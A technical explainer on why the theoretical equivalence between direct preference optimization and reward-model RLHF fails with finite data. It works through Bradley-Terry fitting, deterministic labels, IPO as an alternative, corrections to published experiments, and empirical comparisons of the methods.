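# Why the equivalence between DPO and reward-model reinforcement learning breaks with finite data

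## What the equivalence says and what it assumes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first use the same judgements to train a separate model that scores responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn high scores. DPO drops the scoring model and the reinforcement learning, and trains the language model on the judgements directly.

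The case for using DPO instead of the two-stage method rests on a mathematical result. Under certain assumptions, the language model that minimises the DPO loss is the one that the two-stage method would have produced. This is why the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The mathematics is correct, but it is easy to read more into it than it proves, and this mistake matters most when the data are finite, as they always are in practice.

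### Preference pairs and two-stage RLHF

For a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a *policy*, and π is the policy being trained. Training starts from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually a model that has already learned to answer sensibly by imitating good answers.

To collect data, developers sample two responses to a prompt and ask a person which is better. The prompt, the two responses and the person's choice make up a preference pair, with y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the dispreferred one (w for win, l for lose). In the simplest case, both responses come from π_ref, but developers often reuse public datasets of responses generated by another model. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference on the preferred responses in the data, which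 narrows the mismatch between π_ref and the model that generated them.

People disagree with each other, so a model of their verdicts has to deal in probabilities. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. It attaches a number r(x,y), the reward, to each response, and sets

P(y_1 beats y_2 | x) = σ(r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

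Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A reward difference of log 4, about 1.39 (logarithms here are natural), gives 0.8. The formula uses only the difference, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the probabilities.

In the first stage of RLHF, developers fit rewards to the data by minimising

L(r) = − average of log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

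This is maximum likelihood estimation, which selects the rewards that make the recorded verdicts most probable. The result is the explicit reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. L is called the empirical loss when the average is over the finite dataset, and the population loss when it is over the true distribution of prompts, responses and verdicts, as though the data were unlimited. Developers can only minimise the empirical loss, but much of the theory is about the population loss.

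The second stage trains the policy to maximise, on average over prompts,

(average of r(x,y) over responses drawn from π) − β KL(π, π_ref).

The KL divergence KL(π, π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and β controls how strongly the objective penalises that divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In practice, a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) maximises the objective by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the policy. This takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, which made a shortcut attractive.

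### From the reward to the policy and back

The shortcut exists because the second stage has an exact solution on paper. Fix a prompt and let π be any distribution over responses whatever. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, of the average under π of

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β = log[ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) ].

The denominator inside the last logarithm is almost a probability distribution. It only fails to sum to one. Call its sum over all responses Z(x), and divide by it:

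π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π, π_r) − log Z(x). The term log Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so π_r is the unique optimum. It is the reference policy with the probability of each response multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

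This formula was known before DPO. Its drawback is Z(x), a sum over every response that the model could possibly write, which is far too expensive to compute. The contribution of Rafailov and colleagues was to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own optimal policy:

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The troublesome Z(x) is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

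P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( β log(π_r(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_r(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

No separate reward remains in this expression. Put the trainable policy π where π_r stands, apply maximum likelihood as before, and the DPO loss follows:

L_DPO(π) = − average of log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

This is the loss from the first stage of RLHF, with r replaced by the policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). Each training step pushes the probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, with a different weight for each pair. The weight shrinks as the implicit reward of y_w rises relative to that of y_l, but it never reaches zero. At the start, π equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has the same weight.

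Has this rewriting excluded any rewards? Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues answers that it has not. Count two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities, as the Bradley-Terry formula shows, and they give the same optimal policy, because a shift common to all responses drops out when the policy is rescaled. The theorem then states that if β is positive and π_ref gives every response a positive probability, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref). A further proposition shows that it contains exactly one. The proof consists of subtracting β log Z(x) from any member of the class, and the member it lands on satisfies

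Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) = 1.

The average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy is 1, which just means that the probabilities of π sum to one. This condition fixes the overall level of the rewards for each prompt, which comparisons cannot determine anyway.

So the theorem concerns which rewards can be expressed using an unrestricted policy, but it does not establish which of them a training run will produce.

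### Two responses, worked in full

Suppose one prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, people prefer A with probability 0.8, and β = 1.

In two-stage RLHF, the population loss for the reward model is −0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d), where d = r(A) − r(B). Its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − 0.8, so the minimum is at σ(d) = 0.8, or d = log 4. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so we can set r(B) = 0 and r(A) = log 4. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of A by 4 and that of B by 1, which gives 2 and 0.5. Dividing these by their sum, 2.5, gives the policy (0.8, 0.2).

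DPO reaches the same policy in one step. The reference probabilities are equal and cancel, so the loss is the same expression with log(π(A)/π(B)) in place of d. Its minimum is where π(A) is four times π(B), which gives the policy (0.8, 0.2). The implicit rewards are log 1.6 for A and log 0.4 for B, roughly 0.47 and −0.92. They differ by log 4, as expected, and the average of exp(r/β) under the reference is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.

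The equivalence can hold exactly on a finite dataset. If A wins eight of ten comparisons, for example, the empirical loss is the expression above, so its minimum is the same.

Now raise β to 10. The fitted reward difference is still log 4, because β plays no part in the first stage. But the second stage now multiplies the reference probability of A by 4^(1/10), about 1.149, and A ends up with a probability of about 0.535. DPO agrees: ten times log(π(A)/π(B)) has to equal log 4, which gives the same ratio. People prefer A four times in five, there is no sampling error at all, and the trained policy still chooses A only a little more often than the reference did. Nothing has gone wrong here. A heavy penalty keeps the policy near its starting point by design. (The match between the preference rate of 0.8 and the policy's 0.8 in the first calculation was an accident of β = 1 and a uniform reference.)

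Both calculations rely on the same relation. For any pair of responses, the log-ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy equals their log-ratio under the reference plus the reward difference divided by β. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, start from this relation to argue that the equivalence itself depends on how the reference ranks the pair. The relation also implies that the optimal policy depends on how far apart the rewards are as well as on their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models can therefore order every pair of responses identically and still lead to different policies.

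### Three claims that share a name

The word "equivalence" covers at least three claims about DPO and two-stage RLHF. They differ a great deal in strength.

**(a) A policy is optimal for its own implicit reward.** Any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference does is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective when the reward is that policy's implicit reward. Substituting r = β log(π/π_ref) into the formula for π_r makes exp(r/β) equal to π/π_ref. The reference probabilities then cancel, Z(x) is 1, and the result is π.

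This is algebra, so it is always true, with or without data, training or a Bradley-Terry model. For the same reason, it doesn't show that any particular policy is good. In the example with β = 1, the policy (0.1, 0.9) has implicit rewards of about −1.61 for A and 0.59 for B, and it is optimal for those rewards even though people prefer A. An untrained copy of the reference is also optimal, for a reward of zero everywhere. If "secretly a reward model" means only this, it describes every language model, good or bad.

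**(b) The two losses define the same problem.** If rewards and policies are unrestricted and a finite minimiser exists, minimising the DPO loss is equivalent to minimising the Bradley-Terry reward loss and then solving the second stage exactly. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove this in Proposition 4 of *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

For any reward r with optimal policy π_r, the implicit reward of π_r differs from r only by β log Z(x). This term cancels within each pair, so the reward loss at r equals the DPO loss at π_r. If r minimises the reward loss, then π_r must minimise the DPO loss, because the implicit reward of any policy with a lower DPO loss would have a lower reward loss than r. The converse follows in the same way. This proof holds whether the loss is averaged over a dataset (the empirical loss) or over the true distribution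 (the population loss).

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO on the assumption that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Proposition 4 does not need that assumption. For example, given three responses to a prompt, people might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.7. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. If all three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the responses equal rewards, and both methods return the reference policy. Equal rewards describe these preferences poorly, but the two methods are still equivalent.

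The proviso about a finite minimiser is more serious. Azar and colleagues say they include it to rule out cases in which the loss keeps falling as some rewards go to plus or minus infinity. In such cases neither loss has a minimiser, so the proposition does not apply.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem that does not require unrestricted model classes. It assumes instead that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward functions, that the policy class contains the best DPO policy overall, and that optimisation is exact. Under these assumptions, the two methods have the same set of optima, regardless of how many preference pairs there are or which responses they include.

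The result concerns sets of optima, so it does not establish full equivalence with finite data. The proofs assume a unique minimiser for simplicity, with a note that the argument otherwise holds for sets. If many different rewards fit the data equally well, the two methods have the same set of optimal solutions but may choose different ones.

**(c) The trained policy is the one that two-stage RLHF would give.** A more ambitious version is that the trained policy is optimal for the true reward that generated the human verdicts. Both versions are about the result of training, which is what a developer choosing between the methods would care about. Neither (a) nor (b) is enough to establish (c).

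In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) give conditions under which the equivalence holds. They assume unlimited data, exact optimisation, a reward model that can express the true reward and a policy that can express the corresponding optimum. According to their Proposition 1, both methods then attain the best achievable value of the KL-penalised objective under the true reward. They also note that the original DPO analysis takes both rewards and policies to be tabular, meaning that each combination of prompt and response has its own freely adjustable number. Real language models use one set of parameters for all prompts and responses, so a change made for one also affects others.

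### What the claim about trained policies needs

One requirement of the equivalence is a finite minimiser. The comparisons on a prompt form a graph, with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. By a long-established result, restated in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026), the Bradley-Terry model has a finite fit, unique up to a common shift, if and only if this graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can get from any response to any other by following the arrows. An equivalent test, due to Ford in 1957 and given in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021), is that however the responses are divided into two groups, some member of the first group must have beaten some member of the second.

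This condition is hard to satisfy. With three responses and one comparison per pair, a case that Azar and colleagues use in their experiments, there are eight possible outcomes. In two of them the wins form a circle, so the graph is strongly connected and the fit is finite. In the other six, one response beats both of the others. No arrow leads to that response, so the loss keeps falling as its reward grows. If the raters were indifferent and each verdict were a coin toss, three-quarters of such datasets would have no finite fit.

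Bong and Rinaldo prove that Ford's condition holds with high probability once there are enough comparisons. How many are enough depends on how well the comparisons link the items together and on how lopsided the contests are. Rafailov and colleagues cite this work when they mention that DPO inherits consistency, the property that estimates converge on the truth as data accumulate, "under suitable assumption of the preference data distribution". The claim depends heavily on those assumptions, and Ford's condition is harder to satisfy for the possible responses to a prompt than for a few dozen chess players with long records.

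The comparisons must also include every response that the policy might give, a property of the data known as coverage. If the responses fall into groups with no comparisons between them, no amount of data can determine how responses in different groups rank against each other, as Bong and Rinaldo note. Ford's condition already includes this requirement when applied to all possible responses, but a lack of coverage causes a different kind of failure. The missing rewards are undetermined rather than infinite, and the loss has many minimisers rather than none.

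Finally, the equivalence assumes that the policy class contains π_r, or a policy with the same implicit reward up to a shift for each prompt. The policy class is the set of policies that a model can represent by changing its parameters. If it contains neither, the policy in the class with the smallest DPO loss may differ from the one with the largest KL-penalised reward.

The stronger claim, about the true reward, also requires that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that there is enough data for the fitted rewards to come close to the true ones. Both claims assume that training finds the minimum of its loss.

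The cases below drop these conditions, starting with the existence of a finite minimiser, which can fail for a single pair of responses if the same response is always preferred.

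## A pair whose label never varies

Preferences are deterministic when one response of a pair always beats the other. This is the simplest setting in which the DPO loss has no finite minimiser, and it is central to the critique of DPO that Azar and colleagues first posted in October 2023. They argue that in this setting the penalty for leaving the reference policy has no effect, however large its weight β.

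### An infinite reward gap

If the preferred response y_w wins every time, no finite reward gap d fits the data exactly, because the predicted win probability σ(d) is always below 1. The fit keeps improving as d grows, so d goes to infinity. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of y_w against y_l by exp(d/β), which also goes to infinity for any fixed β. The dispreferred response y_l therefore ends up with probability zero whether β is 0.1 or 1,000.

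The DPO loss leads to the same place without any mention of rewards. With a uniform reference, the reference probabilities cancel, and the loss for the single pair is

−log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π(y_l))) = log(1 + (π(y_l)/π(y_w))^β).

For any positive β, the loss falls whenever the ratio π(y_l)/π(y_w) falls, and it approaches zero only as the ratio does. So no policy that gives y_l a positive probability minimises the loss, because another policy with a smaller ratio always has a lower one. A non-uniform reference multiplies the ratio by a constant, so the argument still holds.

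A large β does slow the process. Let u = log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)). The slope of the loss with respect to u is −βσ(−βu), which shrinks roughly like e^(−βu) as u grows. Suppose plain gradient descent adjusts u directly, in very small steps. Going from even odds to odds of 99 to 1 takes about as long with β = 0.1 as with β = 1, but with β = 10 it takes about 10^16 times as long. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) likewise notes that β can limit how fast training approaches the degenerate policy but can't change which policy it approaches. Real training runs stop long before they reach a limit, so β can greatly affect the resulting policy even when it doesn't change the optimum.

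Azar and colleagues also say that the penalty weakens as preferences become more nearly deterministic, which is true, but it weakens gradually. If y_w wins a fraction q of the time, the DPO optimum gives it odds of (q/(1−q))^(1/β). With β = 10, a preference of 0.99 gives y_w a probability of only 0.61, and even 0.9999 gives only 0.72. When y_w always wins, the probability jumps to 1. With a heavy penalty, nearly all the damage therefore comes from preferences that are exactly deterministic.

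### Why finite data makes this common

A small sample of raters often agrees unanimously on a pair, even though few preferences are unanimous across all possible raters. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 0.8, meaning that a rater prefers one response over the other with probability 0.8. A single label is necessarily one-sided. Three labels all agree with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, and five with probability 0.33. The chance of unanimity falls below 0.05 only with fourteen or more labels, or with 59 or more if the true preference is 0.95.

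With a true preference of 0.8, the population loss has a minimiser, but the empirical loss from one label does not, because it keeps falling as the policy approaches certainty in the response the label favours. One label in five favours the worse response, and minimising the loss on that label drives the probability of the better response towards zero.

A typical preference dataset records a prompt, a winner and a loser, with only one verdict per pair, so every pair is one-sided. Collecting more prompts in the same way still leaves each pair with a single verdict. However, pairs can constrain one another when they share a response or a network, so a dataset with many pairs is harder to analyze than a single pair.

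### Wouldn't a reward model diverge too?

Two-stage RLHF fits its explicit reward model to the same labels. For one unanimous pair with reward gap d, the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)), which has no minimum either. The fitted gap should therefore also grow without limit, and the second stage should produce the same deterministic policy, so the argument so far gives no reason to single out DPO.

The objection is correct about the two objectives. Azar and colleagues reply that, in practice, reward models trained on labels that are all zeros and ones end up underfitted, because training doesn't reach the infinite optimal rewards. They add, citing Christiano and colleagues (2017), that developers have found regularising the reward model to be an important part of RLHF. When the reward gap is finite, β can still affect the policy in the second stage. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses the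 protection that underfitting one provides.

Suppose, for example, that training of the reward model stops when the reward gap is 3, at which point the model predicts that y_w will win 95 per cent of the time. The optimal policy in the second stage then chooses y_w with probability σ(3/β), which is 0.95 for β = 1 and 0.57 for β = 10. A larger penalty therefore still keeps the policy closer to the reference, even though the labels were unanimous.

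But if DPO training stops at the same loss, the policy is again σ(3/β), because the loss on a single pair determines the gap in implicit reward, which is therefore also 3. The two methods also agree under explicit regularisation. Adding a penalty of 0.05d² to the reward loss produces a finite gap of about 1.6. Adding the same penalty to the DPO loss, with the difference in implicit rewards in place of d, gives exactly the policy that the second stage would have given.

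The protection therefore comes from how developers train the reward model, not from merely having a separate one. They can stop the first stage when the reward model predicts held-out verdicts well, then run the second for as long as they like, while β limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. A DPO run has a single stopping point, so developers can't decide when to stop fitting the verdicts separately from when to stop training the policy. This may well be an important advantage of two-stage RLHF, but it doesn't follow from the two objectives, and whether it appears in a given comparison will depend on how long each model trains and how each is regularised.

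### Replacing the logit

Azar and colleagues conclude that the objective itself should keep the penalty effective, without relying on early stopping. They start from a general objective that covers both RLHF and DPO:

maximise (average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) over y from π and y′ from μ) − β KL(π, π_ref).

Here μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, and Ψ is any function that never decreases as the preference probability rises. If Ψ is the logit function, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)), and the Bradley-Terry model holds, then Ψ(P(y beats y′)) = r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the objective becomes the KL-penalised reward of RLHF.

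The problem comes from the logit, which goes to infinity as q approaches 1. Under the logit, raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.9933 also counts for as much as raising one from 0.5 to 0.6. Any bounded Ψ would avoid the infinity, and Azar and colleagues use the simplest, the identity function Ψ(q) = q, which gives identity preference optimization (IPO) its name.

With this choice, the reward of a response is its win rate: the probability that it beats a response drawn from μ. The optimal policy follows from the usual formula:

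π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(win rate of y / β).

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty now limits how far the odds between two responses can move from the reference odds, whatever the labels. The limit is a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 1.1 when β = 10.

Win rates are unknown, and estimating them with another model would bring back the reward model that DPO had removed. The derivation avoids this in three steps. First, define the gap between two responses as

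h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)).

At the optimum, the gap for every pair equals the difference between the two win rates, divided by β, so one could find the optimum by minimising the squared error between the two sides of this equation.

The second step replaces the unknown win rates with labels. Let I be 1 if y beats y′ and 0 if it loses. Azar and colleagues prove that the average of (h(y, y′) − I/β)² differs from the squared error above only by a constant. Although each label records only one comparison, the replacement works because h is a difference of two terms, one for each response. Expanding the square multiplies the labels by one term at a time, and averaging over a response's opponents turns its labels into its win rate. The proof requires the two responses to be independent draws from the same distribution μ.

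In the last step, each recorded comparison enters the loss in both orders, once as (y_w, y_l) with I = 1 and once as (y_l, y_w) with I = 0. The average of (h − 1/β)² and h² is (h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant, so the IPO loss is

L_IPO(π) = average of (h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β))².

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but by less and less. IPO's loss is lowest at a target gap of 1/(2β) and rises beyond it, so training shrinks a gap that exceeds the target.

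For two responses, a uniform reference and a label that never varies, the optimum gives y_w a probability of σ(0.5/β), which is 0.51 for β = 10, 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.99 for β = 0.1. The 0.5 is the difference between the two responses' win rates. Half of the opponents drawn from a uniform μ are copies of the response itself, which count as ties, so y_w has a win rate of 0.75 and y_l has one of 0.25.

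### The experiments, and two results that need correcting

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on problems with no prompt and three possible responses, a, b and c. The policy had one adjustable number (a logit) for each response. They trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.01, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. Adam scales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so it slows down much less than plain gradient descent when the gradient shrinks. The experiments are therefore a good test of which policy each loss eventually approaches, but they don't reliably indicate how quickly a language model would get there.

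In the first dataset, a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, once each. DPO converged to always choosing a for every value of β tested. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when β was large. Solving for its exact optimum by hand gives a, b and c probabilities of about 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32 for β = 10, and 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 for β = 1.

In the next experiment, one response never wins, a problem Azar and colleagues consider more common. With many possible responses and little data, some will appear once or twice and lose each time. According to the paper, DPO drives the probability of such a response to zero regardless of β, while IPO lowers it gradually as β decreases.

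The dataset printed for this experiment, D3, can't produce that result. It has two comparisons, one in which a beats b and one in which b beats a, and neither includes response c. For this kind of policy, log(π(a)/π(b)) is the logit of a minus the logit of b, so neither loss contains the logit of c, and no gradient can change it. The two comparisons also cancel exactly, so the uniform reference, where training starts, already minimises both losses, and both policies should stay there. The November 2023 preprint by Azar and colleagues prints the same two comparisons as the 2024 proceedings, so the error, presumably a missing comparison, is in both.

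Adding a comparison in which b beats c repairs the example and leaves (a, c) unobserved, as the text describes. The two comparisons between a and b still keep their logits equal. Under DPO, the loss for the third comparison keeps falling as the logit of c falls, so the policy tends to (0.5, 0.5, 0) for every β. Under IPO, the logit of c settles 1/(2β) below the other two, which gives c a probability of 0.32 for β = 10, 0.23 for β = 1 and 0.003 for β = 0.1. This matches the behaviour the paper reports, so the misprint does not undermine its conclusion about responses that always lose. IPO does not give the same protection to responses that appear in no comparison.

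The proceedings version adds an experiment with four responses. Each entry below is the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The first three responses form a cycle, and y4 beats each of them three times in four. Azar and colleagues report that with β = 0.1, IPO picks y4 but DPO picks y1, and they attribute the difference to y1 beating y2 almost every time.

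If all pairs are equally common, this result doesn't follow from the table, because the Bradley-Terry fit has to reproduce each response's total number of expected wins and so ranks responses by that total. Against the other three responses, y4 has 2.25 expected wins and y1 has 1.49. With the fitted rewards and β = 0.1, the DPO policy chooses y4 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The general objective with the logit as Ψ, which need not agree with DPO when preferences are cyclic, also puts y4 first. Uneven sampling could explain the reported result, because the fitted reward of y1 ends up slightly above that of y4 if comparisons between y1 and y2 make up nearly all of the data. The experiment still illustrates IPO's control over the distance from the reference, but it's weak evidence that DPO picks the wrong winner.

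### What IPO gives up

IPO keeps the penalty effective by changing the objective the policy optimizes. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes IPO as the ordinary RLHF objective with the expected win rate against the reference policy as its reward. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, arrive at nearly the same reward. They replace the logistic loss for the reward model with a squared loss and show that the best-fitting reward is then the win rate against μ, up to a constant. They also prove an equivalence theorem for the family of losses that includes both. IPO is therefore equivalent to a two-stage method with a different reward model, but it does not match two-stage RLHF on the Bradley-Terry reward, even with unlimited data.

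The table below compares the two targets for two responses and a uniform reference policy. Each entry is the probability that the optimal policy gives to the preferred response.

| β | DPO, wins 80% | IPO, wins 80% | DPO, always wins | IPO, always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | >0.99 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.99 |

Changing β can make DPO match IPO for only one strength of preference at a time. When preferences are close to even, the DPO gap is about four times the IPO gap, so IPO behaves like DPO with β four times as large. For a preference of 0.99, the factor is more than nine. IPO avoids an infinite gap by compressing strong preferences relative to weak ones, so it treats a response that wins 99 per cent of the time much like one that wins 90 per cent of the time. If a strong majority really does indicate a much better response,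 this throws away useful information.

The loss of information is greater when each pair has a single label. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO then gives every pair the same target gap, whether the choice was easy or hard. That target is too large for pairs that are nearly tied and too small for pairs with an obvious winner. Repeated labels reduce the problem, because opposing labels on the same pair make the target smaller. If y_w wins a fraction q of the time, the gap that minimizes the IPO loss is (2q − 1)/(2β). With one label per pair, only other pairs that involve the same or similar responses can moderate the gap.

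Another drawback of IPO is that its target depends on which responses were sampled. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the optimal IPO policy as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference policy and the sampling distribution μ. Suppose that A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.8, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, so that A beats C with probability 0.94. The Bradley-Terry reward gap between A and B is log 4, however often each response is sampled. Under IPO, the difference between their win rates is 0.25 if the three responses are equally common, but 0.17 if C makes up 80 per cent of the samples, because both A and B beat C easily. Adding weak responses to the dataset therefore weakens the learned preference for A over B, even though the underlying preference probabilities stay the same.

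In return, IPO doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. A win rate has a clear meaning even when preferences run in a cycle. The argument about deterministic preferences doesn't settle whether a win rate is a better target than the Bradley-Terry reward, which depends on what the developer wants.

### IPO in language models

If DPO's missing minimiser were the main problem in practice, IPO should do clearly better in language models. One study gives this prediction some support. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. IPO generally ended closer to the reference than DPO did for the same constraint. It was also less prone to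 over-optimisation, in which quality first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference. The 6.9-billion-parameter IPO models showed little or no over-optimisation.

In the same experiments, the final KL divergence after one pass through the data clearly depended on β for all three methods, including DPO, so the claim that DPO ignores β should not be taken too literally. The one-pair calculation suggests this dependence for training that stops early. But stopping after one pass did not prevent over-optimisation. With a weak penalty, models did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

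Tang and colleagues found less of a difference. Their evidence is notable because six of the seven people who wrote the IPO paper also worked on this one. They trained summarisation models with six loss functions, including those of DPO and IPO, over a wide range of β, and judged the results with a separate preference model of 11 billion parameters. With every loss, quality rose and then fell, peaking at a similar level and a similar KL divergence. The best β was about 1 for IPO's squared loss and about 10 for most of the others. At large β, the squared loss also kept the policy closer to the reference. Tang and colleagues remark that real preferences are almost never deterministic, and that losses like DPO's behave reasonably well in practice. This doesn't fully answer the finite-data argument, because recorded preferences are often deterministic even if true ones rarely are.

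The most controlled comparison is in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), which tuned eight methods under a common procedure, trying at least six values of β for each and several learning rates for most. On Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter model won 91.2 per cent of its comparisons after DPO and 91.4 per cent after IPO. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult requests in which a language model judges the answers, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 19.0 after DPO and 19.1 after IPO. These differences are far too small to show that either method is better. *POPI* (2025), which trains models to adapt to individual users, also reports comparable performance when IPO replaces DPO.

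The tuned values of β help explain the tie. The best β for IPO was 0.005 on the summaries and 0.001 in the three other setups that Gorbatovski and colleagues report alongside it. A β of 0.001 means a target gap of 500. Reaching that gap would change the odds between the two responses by a factor of e^500, or about 10^217. IPO's guarantee is still true, but the bound is so loose that it hardly holds the policy near its reference.

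In this range the two losses also produce nearly the same updates. When a pair's gap has reached 20, its odds have already changed by a factor of nearly half a billion. Yet the push on that pair is still 96 per cent as strong as at the start of training under IPO with β = 0.001, and 97 per cent as strong under DPO with β = 0.003, the best value for the 8-billion-parameter model. At this point it makes little difference that IPO has a finite target and DPO has no minimum. Tang and colleagues show mathematically that, near the reference policy, every smooth loss in their family approximates a squared loss with a suitably adjusted β. In the four setups of Gorbatovski and colleagues, the best β for DPO was between three and ten times the best β for IPO, in line with the factor of about four that applies when preferences are close to even.

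The argument about deterministic preferences is about the minimum of the loss, and well-tuned training stays far from that minimum, so the tie doesn't refute the argument. But the tie does suggest that the missing minimum isn't what usually limits DPO in practice, since a loss that has a minimum performs no better once both are tuned.

IPO can also do worse than DPO. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) trained a language model to learn new facts from synthetic preference pairs and tested it on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. IPO's score fell from 55.7 at its best checkpoint to 46.0 at the end of the run, while DPO's fell from 56.0 to 54.6. The test used one random seed and the same learning rate for both methods, and IPO might have declined less if it had been tuned separately.

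The software may also have contributed. The IPO loss in that test came from TRL, a widely used training library, which divides each response's log-likelihood by its length before comparing the gap with the target. The target 1/(2β) therefore applies to the average per token. With β = 0.1 and two responses of 100 tokens each, a target of 5 per token amounts to a total gap of 500, the same as β = 0.001 without the division. A developer who chose β = 0.1 from the paper's formula, expecting a total gap of 5, would get a constraint a hundred times looser.

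## A reference model that ranks the pair the wrong way

With unanimous labels, the problem lies in the data, but Yang and colleagues trace a problem to the reference policy. In a paper that appeared in May 2026 and then at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they argue that DPO and two-stage RLHF agree only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. If that is right, DPO can go wrong even with unlimited data and accurate labels when the reference favours bad answers, which is when developers most need DPO to work.

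### The condition

Write δ(π) for log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), which is positive when a policy favours the preferred response, and Δ for the true reward gap between the two responses. As noted earlier, the optimal policy π_r satisfies

δ(π_r) = δ(π_ref) + Δ/β,

so it favours y_w only if δ(π_ref) > −Δ/β. A reference can rank the pair wrongly and still pass this test, provided the reward gap is large enough to overturn the ranking.

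Yang and colleagues' central theorem states that DPO and reward-model reinforcement learning optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the inequality holds for every pair in the dataset. When it fails, they argue, DPO optimises only a relative advantage, δ(π) − δ(π_ref), which can grow while the policy still favours the worse response. They call the set of policies with δ(π) above δ(π_ref) but below zero the "undesirable solution space".

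They report that the condition fails for 45.5 per cent of pairs in a standard preference dataset, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1. The values of δ(π_ref) have a standard deviation of 46.69, while Δ/β averages only 0.20. That average implies a typical reward gap of 0.02, and under the Bradley-Terry model a response with that advantage wins 50.5 per cent of the time. This is suspiciously close to even, so the scores used in place of the true reward are probably on some other scale. Even if every pair had a reward gap of log 3 (a preference of 0.75), the failure rate would fall only to about 37 per cent, assuming the values of δ(π_ref) are roughly normal.

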